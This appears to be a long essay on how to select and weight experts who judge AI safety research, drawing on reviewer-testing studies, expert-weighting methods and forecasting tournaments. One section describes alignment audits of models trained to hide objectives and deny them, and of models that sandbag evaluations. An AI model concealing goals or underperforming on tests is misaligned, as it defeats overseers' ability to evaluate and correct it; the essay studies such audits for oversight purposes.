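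d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. For the two reviewers,

A: z(0.8) − z(0.6) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

B: z(0.6) − z(0.1) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53.

A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero. Lowering the threshold for flagging a paper raises both hits and false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged. Under the model, if B flagged 60% of sound papers, as A does, B would catch about 96% of the flawed ones. B could match A's eight hits out of ten while flagging only about 24% of sound papers.

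A selector might still prefer A, because approving a flawed safety result could be much worse than rejecting a sound one. But the selector can correct B's leniency by asking for stricter reviews, and a similar request wouldn't make A more discerning. A's approvals are also no safer than B's in this example, since A approves only six papers and two of them are flawed.

Twenty papers are too few to show which reviewer is better, though. The difference in d′ is 0.95, with a standard error of about 0.90. Testers would need roughly 37 papers of each kind for a difference this large to reach two standard errors. At three hours per paper, each candidate would need more than five weeks of full-time work. Testers can shorten this by using extracts or by asking how likely each paper is to be flawed, which gives more information than a yes or no.

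### What journal reviewers catch

Medical journals began testing their own reviewers in the 1990s. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed two on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to how many they noticed. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, adds that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

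Much of the spread in these scores could be luck rather than skill. If all the reviewers had the same one-in-four chance of spotting each weakness, about 10% would find none. So if one candidate finds three errors in a single paper and another finds one, a selector should not read much into the difference.

A larger trial produced similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors, or about 30%. They most often noticed biased assignment of patients to treatments. Schroter and colleagues warn editors especially about errors concerning the context of a study. Such errors seem close to what a panel has to judge, since a well-run experiment can still be presented as evidence for something it doesn't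 show.

The trial also tested whether training helps. Some reviewers attended a workshop, others worked through a self-taught package, and a control group did neither. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that the two trained groups then found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 for the control group. Six months later, there was no longer evidence of a benefit. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* puts the improvement at about half an error out of nine and rates the evidence as low certainty.

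Even that temporary improvement may not reflect better judgment. The two trained groups were also more likely to recommend rejection, at 92% and 84%, compared with 76% for the untrained group. Every paper in the trial contained planted errors, so the results can't show whether training helped reviewers tell flawed papers from sound ones or just made them more critical, like reviewer A.

Using several reviewers helps more reliably. If each catches 30% of the errors and their misses are independent, five reviewers together will catch 83%. Real reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors, so the true figure would be lower. This is a reason to choose panel members who find different errors. A selector can identify them by comparing which errors each candidate caught, as well as how many.

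### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Testers can also plant the flaw in a model. In this kind of alignment audit, they train a model to have a hidden objective and ask a team to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams succeeded. That is encouraging about human auditors in general, but four results from one model are little evidence of which auditors are best, and nobody can retake the test after learning the answer.

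*AuditBench* makes repetition easier by providing 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. It uses an AI agent as the investigator so that audits can be repeated and tools compared. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat access and 58% with the best tool, which had a second model generate varied prompts. That tool reached 87% on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less on models that had learned from examples of it.

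A test of people would need to hold all this constant. If one candidate has a better tool or an easier model than another, the difference in their scores mostly reflects that. *AuditBench* also suggests how to avoid testing skill with tools. Some tools turned up good evidence that the agent failed to use, either because it couldn't separate the evidence from noise or didn't form the right hypothesis from it. Testers could give every candidate the same printout of evidence and ask what they conclude, which is closer to the panel's job than running the tools.

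Audits also need benign models, for the same reason that tests of reviewers need sound papers. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of three or four people five models. Two had been trained to hide some of their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and the other three had odd but harmless behaviors. After up to 160 person-hours, the team classified only one of the five correctly, catching one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly.

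If only hits count, the team scored one out of two on its first result, but that score hides how unreliable its alarms were. Still, the exercise doesn't show that the team had poor judgment, because the available tools may have been inadequate. Taylor and colleagues later tried more methods and found no strong evidence that the team would have won by using them. It would take several teams examining the same models with the same tools to tell whether the auditors were bad or the problem was hard.

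### From test scores to weights

After testing a group of experts, a selector can choose the best or combine all their opinions, giving more weight to some than to others. Roger Cooke's "classical model", from the 1980s, takes the second approach. Organisations have used it for questions such as nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and the behaviour of ice sheets, where a decision can't wait for the outcome.

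This method uses seed questions instead of planted errors. Experts answer the questions the organisers want answered, along with some seed questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. One seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that they think is 90% likely to contain the truth, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above.

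If an expert's uncertainty is right, then over 20 seed questions about one answer should fall below the range, nine between its bottom and the median, nine between the median and its top, and one above. Let pᵢ be these expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and sᵢ the actual shares. For N questions, the model computes

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives a p-value, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected pattern by at least this much. Cooke calls it statistical accuracy, and higher is better.

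| Answers below the range | Lower half of range | Upper half of range | Above the range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

An expert could get a high p-value by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also measures informativeness, which is how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with an even spread. If the plausible values run from 0 to 100, a range of 40 to 60 with a median of 50 scores about 1.15, while a range of 10 to 90 with the same median scores about 0.04.

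An expert's score is the p-value multiplied by the informativeness. Experts whose p-value is below a threshold get no weight, and the others are weighted by their scores. The model sets the threshold where the combined forecast scores best on the seed questions. The p-value can fall a hundredfold when an expert is overconfident, as the last two rows of the table show, so giving narrow ranges rarely makes up for being wrong too often.

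This weights calibration much more heavily than the Brier score does. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) compares two forecasters who predict rain on 1,000 days, each using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, which Cooke treats as a defect of such scores. Someone choosing between them may reasonably prefer the second forecaster, whose poor calibration is easy to correct.

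The weights can also be unstable. In one of Cooke's examples, two of eight experts received all the weight, and one of them got 77%. Removing a single one of the 23 seed questions could move that expert's share as low as 41% or as high as 100%. With five seed questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time has a 24% chance of getting a higher p-value than a perfectly calibrated expert. With ten questions, the chance is 14%.

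### How much the weighting gains

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally, using 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They calculated performance weights from about 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for the possible ways of dividing the questions. Performance weighting did better in 42 of the 49 studies.

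They also checked whether the differences between experts were just luck, by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members. If the experts were equally good, the shuffled panels would look much like the real ones, but the two differed at significance levels between one in a million and one in a trillion.

Earlier tests had disagreed. Cooke recounts that Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, predicted it from the others, and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

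Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weighting, because each removal favours whoever was wrong about the missing question. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance of heads, another gives 20%, and a coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The two deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast of heads is 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses contain one extra head, so the first expert looks four times as credible as the second and the combined forecast of heads rises to 68%. That leaves only 32% for tails, which was the result of the missing toss. The argument is sound for this example, and in a later analysis of 62 studies, which divided the questions in many other ways, performance weights were ahead in 45.

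The size of the advantage depends on the measure. Cooke and colleagues report that the weighted forecasts scored 1.63 times as well on average, but that score combines p-value and informativeness in the same way as the score the weights are chosen to maximise. The weighted forecasts were slightly worse on statistical accuracy (0.43 against 0.54) and scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges.

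A simpler measure is how close the forecasts came to the truth. Combining the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights was 1.46 times as accurate as averaging their medians, which is what most people would do. With the best version of the performance weights, it was 1.65 times as accurate. Performance weighting therefore improved accuracy by only about 13% over equal weighting, and most of the remaining gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were and using the answers. A selector with few seed questions would lose little accuracy by weighting panel members equally, after excluding those who are badly overconfident.

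### Whether planted flaws resemble the errors that matter

A high score on planted flaws is useful only if the people who catch them also catch errors that nobody planted. Callaham and colleagues (1998) provide some evidence that they do. They sent 124 journal reviewers a fictitious manuscript containing flaws, and compared the number each person reported with editors' ratings of that person's real reviews. The correlation was 0.53, which is respectable for a test with one manuscript, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. But the ratings are editors' opinions, and editors may be impressed by long lists of criticisms whether or not they are right.

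Planted errors may be less representative of the errors in automated alignment research, because a tester can plant only the kinds of error that someone has thought of, and AI agents may make mistakes that people don't. Tests built around sabotage also leave out the large category of unintentional errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce a catastrophically misleading safety case even if no agent is trying to undermine it.

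Missing information is a particular worry. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. In the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. A report on an honesty test could have the same kind of flaw if it never mentioned whether the model could tell it was being tested. Litvak did not measure false alarms and says nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

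Testers can include omissions among the flaws and vary how hard the errors are to see. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does this with papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and the strongest AI reviewers caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. A test of people could use the same design. If the same candidates did best on obvious, moderate and subtle errors, it would be more reasonable to expect them to do best on even subtler ones. If the ranking changed at each level, the selector would know not to rely on the easy questions.

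As with forecasting, a candidate's score may reflect an AI tool's skill. The best system caught 81% of the errors planted in the machine learning papers, and two others caught less than 3%, so the choice of tool could affect the score more than the candidate's own judgment does. Testers could run the best available tools first and use only the errors those tools miss.

Tests could also use errors that arose naturally. Laboratories could save AI-written research in which someone later found a serious mistake, and give candidates the version from before the discovery. These would be real errors of the right kind, but they would include only those that somebody eventually noticed. The laboratory would have to keep the errors private so that candidates had not already heard about them.

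A test can still rule people out when the flaws they are asked to find are easier than real ones. Someone who repeatedly misses simple errors, despite having enough time and a reason to try, is unlikely to be good at finding difficult ones.

Testers can even plant some errors of reasoning. For example, they could write two sets of ten short papers suggesting that an AI agent is not scheming. In one set, the papers' results are independent, and in the other they all depend on a single theory of how models behave. Each candidate reads both sets and estimates the chance of scheming for each. With the numbers from the earlier illustration, the right answers are about one in a thousand for the first set and as much as one in three for the second. A candidate who gives similar answers to both has missed the dependence. The testers can mark the answers because they invented the evidence. They can't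 set a similar question about whether today's honesty tests reveal anything about a far more capable model, because they don't know the answer.

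## Does skill shown where feedback is fast carry over to where it is slow?

Scored forecasts, planted errors and published experiments all test people on questions whose answers are already known or will be known fairly soon. An oversight panel would also have to judge claims about much more capable systems, and people might discover its mistakes only after a developer had released a dangerous model. People who favour testing candidates expect skill on questions with fast feedback to carry over, at least in part, to questions with slow feedback. Sceptics think that judging well without feedback is a separate and rarer skill. If they are right, a selector could test candidates thoroughly and still pick people who are bad at the most important part of the job.

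### When experience produces good judgment

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust experienced professionals. Gary Klein was impressed by the commanders of firefighting crews he studied, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would go, and carried it out if they saw no problem. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

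The psychologists Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, though at first they can't explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would reliably predict it. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a consensus has emerged since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

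People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his hunches kept coming true. A reviewer of AI research could be misled in a similar way. If developers train away every kind of misbehaviour the reviewer reports, later tests will look clean and the reviewer will become more confident in the training, whether the model has improved or has learned to hide the misbehaviour.

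Professionals with real skill often have it in only part of their job, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced. These professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, which makes them confident, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

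### Where alignment research fits

Experimental alignment research meets both conditions fairly well. Someone who tests ways to reduce false answers may run several experiments a week and see each result within hours. After a few years they have probably developed real intuition about which experiments will work. That intuition may not last, since each generation of models may behave differently from the one before.

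Conceptual research clearly lacks the feedback. A researcher could think about superintelligence for twenty years without finding out that they were wrong. It is harder to say whether the subject is regular. There may be stable relationships between how developers train a system and what goals it ends up with, which nobody has yet been able to learn, or the outcome may depend on details that nobody can foresee. Kahneman and Klein think the second is true of long-term political forecasting, where Tetlock's experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

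If the outcome is unpredictable, nobody has the skill the selector wants. If the subject follows regular patterns but nobody has had feedback on it, someone might still reach the right answer by reasoning. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitive judgments, not long arguments. An astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead without having checked a forecast that long, because the same laws govern next year's eclipses. Alignment researchers have no theory that reliable. They have to judge whether premises are plausible, and they rely on intuition for much of that.

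A candidate's confidence is a poor guide to how good their intuition is. Kahneman and Klein observe that confidence often depends on the consistency of people's information rather than its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them very sure. The ten papers that share one theory of how models behave would have this effect on a careless reviewer. Willingness to decline a question may be a better sign. Weather forecasters and engineers usually resist requests to judge matters outside their competence, and a selector could ask candidates which safety claims they would refuse to assess. But candidates can easily fake this modesty once they know it counts in their favour.

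### Research success and strategic judgment

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that people defer too much to successful researchers, and uses himself as the example. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (Nanda, 2025), he describes giving talks about his research and then getting questions about whether interpretability will really help with alignment. He thinks audiences take his answers far too seriously. A good research record is some evidence of good judgment about such questions, he says, but weak evidence. (Later in the essay he calls it "moderate", but still far from sufficient.)

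Nanda's main reason is the difference in feedback. Interpretability researchers find out from experiments fairly quickly when they are wrong. On long-term questions, they have to rely on past trends and analogies, and can't easily know whether they are talking nonsense. Nanda thinks some researchers thrive on feedback and do much worse without it, forming bad opinions about the big picture and never correcting them because they never get enough evidence to change their minds.

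Publications are particularly hard to interpret because experiments can correct a researcher's mistakes before anyone else sees them. A researcher who starts with poor hunches and quickly abandons those that fail may publish work that looks as strong as that of someone whose hunches were good from the start. Predictions recorded before the results come in would reveal the difference, as would a test with planted errors, because both require the candidate to commit to a judgment before learning the answer. These measures are therefore better than a publication list for the selector's purpose, but they still can't show how someone would do on a subject where they have never had feedback.

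Nanda makes a partial exception for groundbreaking work, such as Chris Olah's early research on circuits inside neural networks, especially if someone does it more than once. Even then, he says, such work shows that the person can achieve ambitious research goals, but not necessarily that they can tell which goals will matter. He also lists things that most researchers know little about, including the politics of AI development and how much companies will sacrifice for safety. A panel that only judges research would need less of this knowledge, but it would need what he considers most important about technical knowledge, which is knowing enough to notice when one is deeply confused. So his point about feedback applies to the panel more directly than his point about politics. He bases both points on his own experience of the field and offers no data.

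One reader of the essay, who works in AI policy, replied that the kind of research matters. Feedback in interpretability is so good that the field may give people little practice at strategic thinking, while slower fields, such as the study of AI's effects on society, may train it well. On this view, a selector should look for people who have worked where answers come slowly. Nanda asked how to tell who was good in those fields, since little feedback also means little evidence about who was right. The reader suggested looking for people with influence over policy, or people who had spotted something important years before it became relevant. Nanda thought that political influence was a different skill, and that spotting things early was just a special case of a good forecasting record. The reader agreed, but pointed out that no Brier score would measure the ability to spot things early. Forecasting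 tests do miss this ability, because the organisers write the questions and a candidate gets no credit for thinking of one that nobody else has asked.

Another reader doubted that the argument should change whom anyone listens to. If researchers can't reliably recognise good strategic thinkers, an outsider may have no better guide than research success, and should keep the same ranking of candidates but be less certain about all of them. That seems right for someone who has only publications to go on, but someone who can also get records of the candidates' predictions has a reason to change the ranking.

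When readers asked how to recognise good strategic judgment, Nanda said he had no great answer. He looks for people with a non-trivial record of predictions. He also gives credit to people whose views on subjects he knows well once seemed wrong or even ridiculous to him, but whom he later decided had been right. This second method is less vulnerable than asking people whom they respect to Nguyen's runaway echo chamber, in which people come to trust whoever agrees with them, because it credits only people who once disagreed. A selector could ask each candidate, "Which colleagues have changed your mind about a technical question, and how?"

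### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The closest thing to a large test of carry-over is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts between June and October 2022. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were about the next few years, and others were about threats to humanity by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions had resolved, and that September the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

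According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a statistically insignificant difference. If scores are normally distributed, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

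AI progress surprised almost everyone, superforecasters most of all. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
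| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The two groups were nearly tied overall, but their relative accuracy varied by subject, so the AI questions matter more for choosing people to judge AI research. However, four AI questions are very little evidence, especially since all four surprises had the same cause. If forecasters' errors on them had a correlation of 0.8, then by the earlier formula for related questions, they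 are worth only about 1.2 independent questions.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is consistent with a review Kahneman and Klein cite of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas beat human judges in 63 and lost in 8. But a formula can't replace an oversight panel, because building a formula requires a measurable outcome and many similar cases.

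### What the missing correlation means

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose views about long-run risk deserved more trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Accuracy on short-run questions therefore favours neither side in the argument about long-run risk. If the best forecasters had been much more worried than the others, an outsider would have had some reason to worry more. But accurate forecasters might still judge long-run questions better than other people do. The tournament could not test this because nobody knows the long-run answers, so it could only compare accuracy on short-run questions with opinions about long-run ones.

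An invented example with six forecasters shows the difference. The "best estimate" is the most accurate figure anyone could reach from the available evidence.

| Short-run record | Estimates of a long-run risk | Median | Average error if the best estimate is 5% | Average error if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4%, 5%, 6% | 5% | 0.7 points | 15 points |
| Inaccurate | 1%, 5%, 9% | 5% | 2.7 points | 15 points |

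Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions has no correlation with the size of their estimate on the long-run question. The accurate forecasters are much better on the long-run question too if the best estimate is 5%, but no better if it is 20%. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which is true. It would help a little to know whether accurate forecasters agree with one another more closely than others do, although they might agree because they share a method.

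The tournament could also have missed a weak relationship. Even with all 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Scores on 38 questions are noisy, and many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, which almost any sensible forecaster gets right. If the scores were about as reliable as the volunteers' records in the geopolitical tournament, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as roughly 0.2 × √0.4, or 0.13, and would fall short of significance more often than not.

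Waiting to see which forecasts come true would settle little. In a separate exercise with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. If 2100 arrives without one, that outcome will favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1 (0.9988 to 0.80), so someone who began at even odds would end up 56% confident in the sceptics' figure.

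The 22 participants therefore looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and would change their beliefs about the risk as much as possible. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments with a similar aim, which would hold people accountable for short-term accuracy while trying to make progress on long-term disputes. A selector could similarly ask each candidate which experimental result would most change their mind about a safety claim, then score their forecast of that result. The score would at least concern something the candidate considers relevant, though others could still dispute whether it is.

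### What later results could add

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, when the institute can check whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, which the 2025 data could not show. The questions include computer research spending in the US, labour force participation in wealthy countries, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this last outcome a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The Bostrom question is a weaker test than the spending figures because it depends on one person's opinion. The 2030 results will come too late for anyone who has to appoint a panel soon.

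A newer project will produce records faster, all of them about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts, including leading AI scientists, economists and staff at frontier companies, who answer forecasting questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions, and the organisers plan to continue until 2028. Many questions cover several dates, such as 2026, 2030 and 2040, so the results could eventually show whether the same people are accurate at both short and long range.

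So far, the experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on a benchmark of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The panel also forecast METR's "time horizon", which is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In spring 2026 the median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

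One panellist, Todd (2026), informally compared the groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. Todd chose which forecasts to review and mainly compared groups, so his article doesn't identify the individual experts with the best judgment. The institute has said it wants to find its most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics. Unless questions on those topics also resolve, this would again compare forecasters' accuracy on some topics with their opinions on others.

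The superforecasters' errors are evidence that skill can fail to carry over between subjects, even when answers arrive quickly. Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, meaning that techniques that work in other fields seem to fail there. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September. Perhaps forecasters had learned from elections and wars, where expecting little change is often right, and kept that habit in a field that was changing very fast.

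People who forecast AI well may still forecast politics and culture poorly. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo was right that chatbots would develop into agents, but mostly wrong about politics and culture. For example, he expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks. The technical and political forecasts covered the same five years, so a longer wait for feedback doesn't explain the difference. Nardo argues that technical progress follows trends that people can extend, while politics does not. One essay is a small sample, but the pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's view that good judgment depends on the regularity of the subject as well as on feedback.

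Being good at forecasting AI progress doesn't necessarily make someone good at judging alignment, even though both are technical. Nardo credits such forecasters with having predicted misalignment by conceptual reasoning, but the successes in the article are mainly about capabilities and commercial growth. Nobody has a trend line for predicting whether a safety method will keep working on a system far more capable than people.

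A selector who can't wait until 2030 could look for claims that candidates made years ago and that researchers can now check. A few are public, including forecasts by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and others may survive in old papers and emails. The selector could then see whether the candidates who best predict next month's experiments also made the best predictions five years ago. If they did not, the quick tests should count for less when the panel judges claims about much more capable systems.

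## How well do researchers predict the results of experiments?

Asking researchers to predict experiments tests them on their own subject instead of on elections or food prices. The results often arrive within weeks, and a researcher who has written down a probability can't later claim to have expected something else. Few existing tests of research judgment prevent this, because most are retrospective, as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) note in *TasteVal*. Some, for example, ask for a ranking of finished papers.

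Hindsight has already been a problem in alignment. In 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code also made it malicious on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they had hidden this result in a long list of possible ones and asked other researchers how surprising each would be. Those researchers found the real result highly surprising, according to Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). But *On Emergent Misalignment* records that once the result was public, a number of people on Twitter said everyone had expected it.

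Someone choosing between researchers would want to know whether a few people in that survey did expect the result, and whether the same people also predict other surprising results. If all researchers predict experiments about equally well, their scores can't help with that choice.

### Ten predictions about one paper

In early May 2024 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into a great many "features", in the hope that each one matches an idea a person can understand. When the paper came out later that month, Casper judged that it had done the first three things on his list and none of the others.

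| What the paper would include | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging by eye whether features make sense | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder that beats standard methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
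| A model that loses abilities outside the autoencoder's training data | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour found in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a new bug absent from that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Using the autoencoder to detect anomalies | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Adversarial training that disturbs the features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
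| Arbitrary edits to behaviour, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.022** |

Casper's score of 0.022 is excellent, since always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. It is also better than the score of about 0.10 he could have expected if his probabilities were exactly right. In that case, if the ten questions were also independent, he would have had about a one in four chance of getting all of them on the right side of 50%.

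Casper published a different number, −0.74, which is easy to mistake for a bad forecasting score. It is his rating of the paper. He gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and took away p points for each thing it did not do, where p was his probability. Adding these up gives the number of things the paper did minus the number he expected:

3 − 3.74 = −0.74

The paper therefore did slightly less than he had expected. This number is a poor measure of his accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Someone who gave all ten predictions a 30% chance would have rated the paper at exactly zero, but their Brier score would have been 0.21, more than nine times Casper's.

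A simple rule would have done even better than Casper. When he explained his predictions, he pointed out that other researchers had already done the first three things, while most of the rest would have been new advances. Giving 90% to everything that had been done before and 10% to everything else would have scored 0.01. Casper deserves some credit for drawing that distinction, but the forecasts did not take much skill beyond that.

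He also judged the outcomes himself, and two of them were debatable. He decided that Anthropic's experiments on safety-relevant features counted as demonstrating a useful type of task, but not as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, because Anthropic had not shown that its technique could compete with other methods. The prediction's headline did not include that requirement, although his original explanation did, as the full wording in Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* shows. Reversing the first decision would raise his Brier score to 0.082, reversing the second would raise it to 0.072, and reversing both would raise it to 0.132. His score would still be better than a coin-flipper's, but up to six times worse than the one in the table.

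A question on Manifold, a prediction-market site, was whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year. The person who wrote it agreed with Casper that the first three had clearly happened and the others hadn't. The question resolved "no" in June 2025, which is some evidence that the harder items really were hard, though four more could have happened without changing the answer.

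All ten predictions also concern one paper. If Anthropic had decided to show that its technique worked on a large model and leave comparisons with rival methods for later, that one decision would explain most of the seven failures. Casper was therefore partly predicting what the company would try and publish. For example, he thought Anthropic was interested in adversarial training on the features, but gave it a 10% chance because he didn't think anyone there was working on it.

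When Casper later made eight predictions about the next such paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, his probabilities added up to 165%. A member of DeepMind's interpretability team replied that the total should be well under 100%, at least for a paper from DeepMind, because the team would probably publish each of those successes in a separate paper. They suggested asking instead whether each result would appear by a given date. Insiders have an advantage in predicting the next paper, but that advantage has little to do with judging research.

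Nobody else is known to have forecast the same ten items, so we can't tell whether Casper had unusual insight or whether most interpretability researchers would have given similar answers. This is the biggest limitation for someone selecting researchers.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked several researchers the same questions. For each question, the researchers compared two competing ideas from a conference paper, such as two methods of getting a model to break its rules, and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answer was the idea that had won on more of the benchmarks in the paper.

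The human test used 45 difficult pairs of ideas from natural language processing. The pairs covered five topics, including alignment and reasoning, and five researchers answered the questions on each topic. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic. The researchers averaged nine minutes per answer. The study excluded three answers from people who had already read about both ideas.

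| Who chose | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding earlier papers | 29 | 64.4% |

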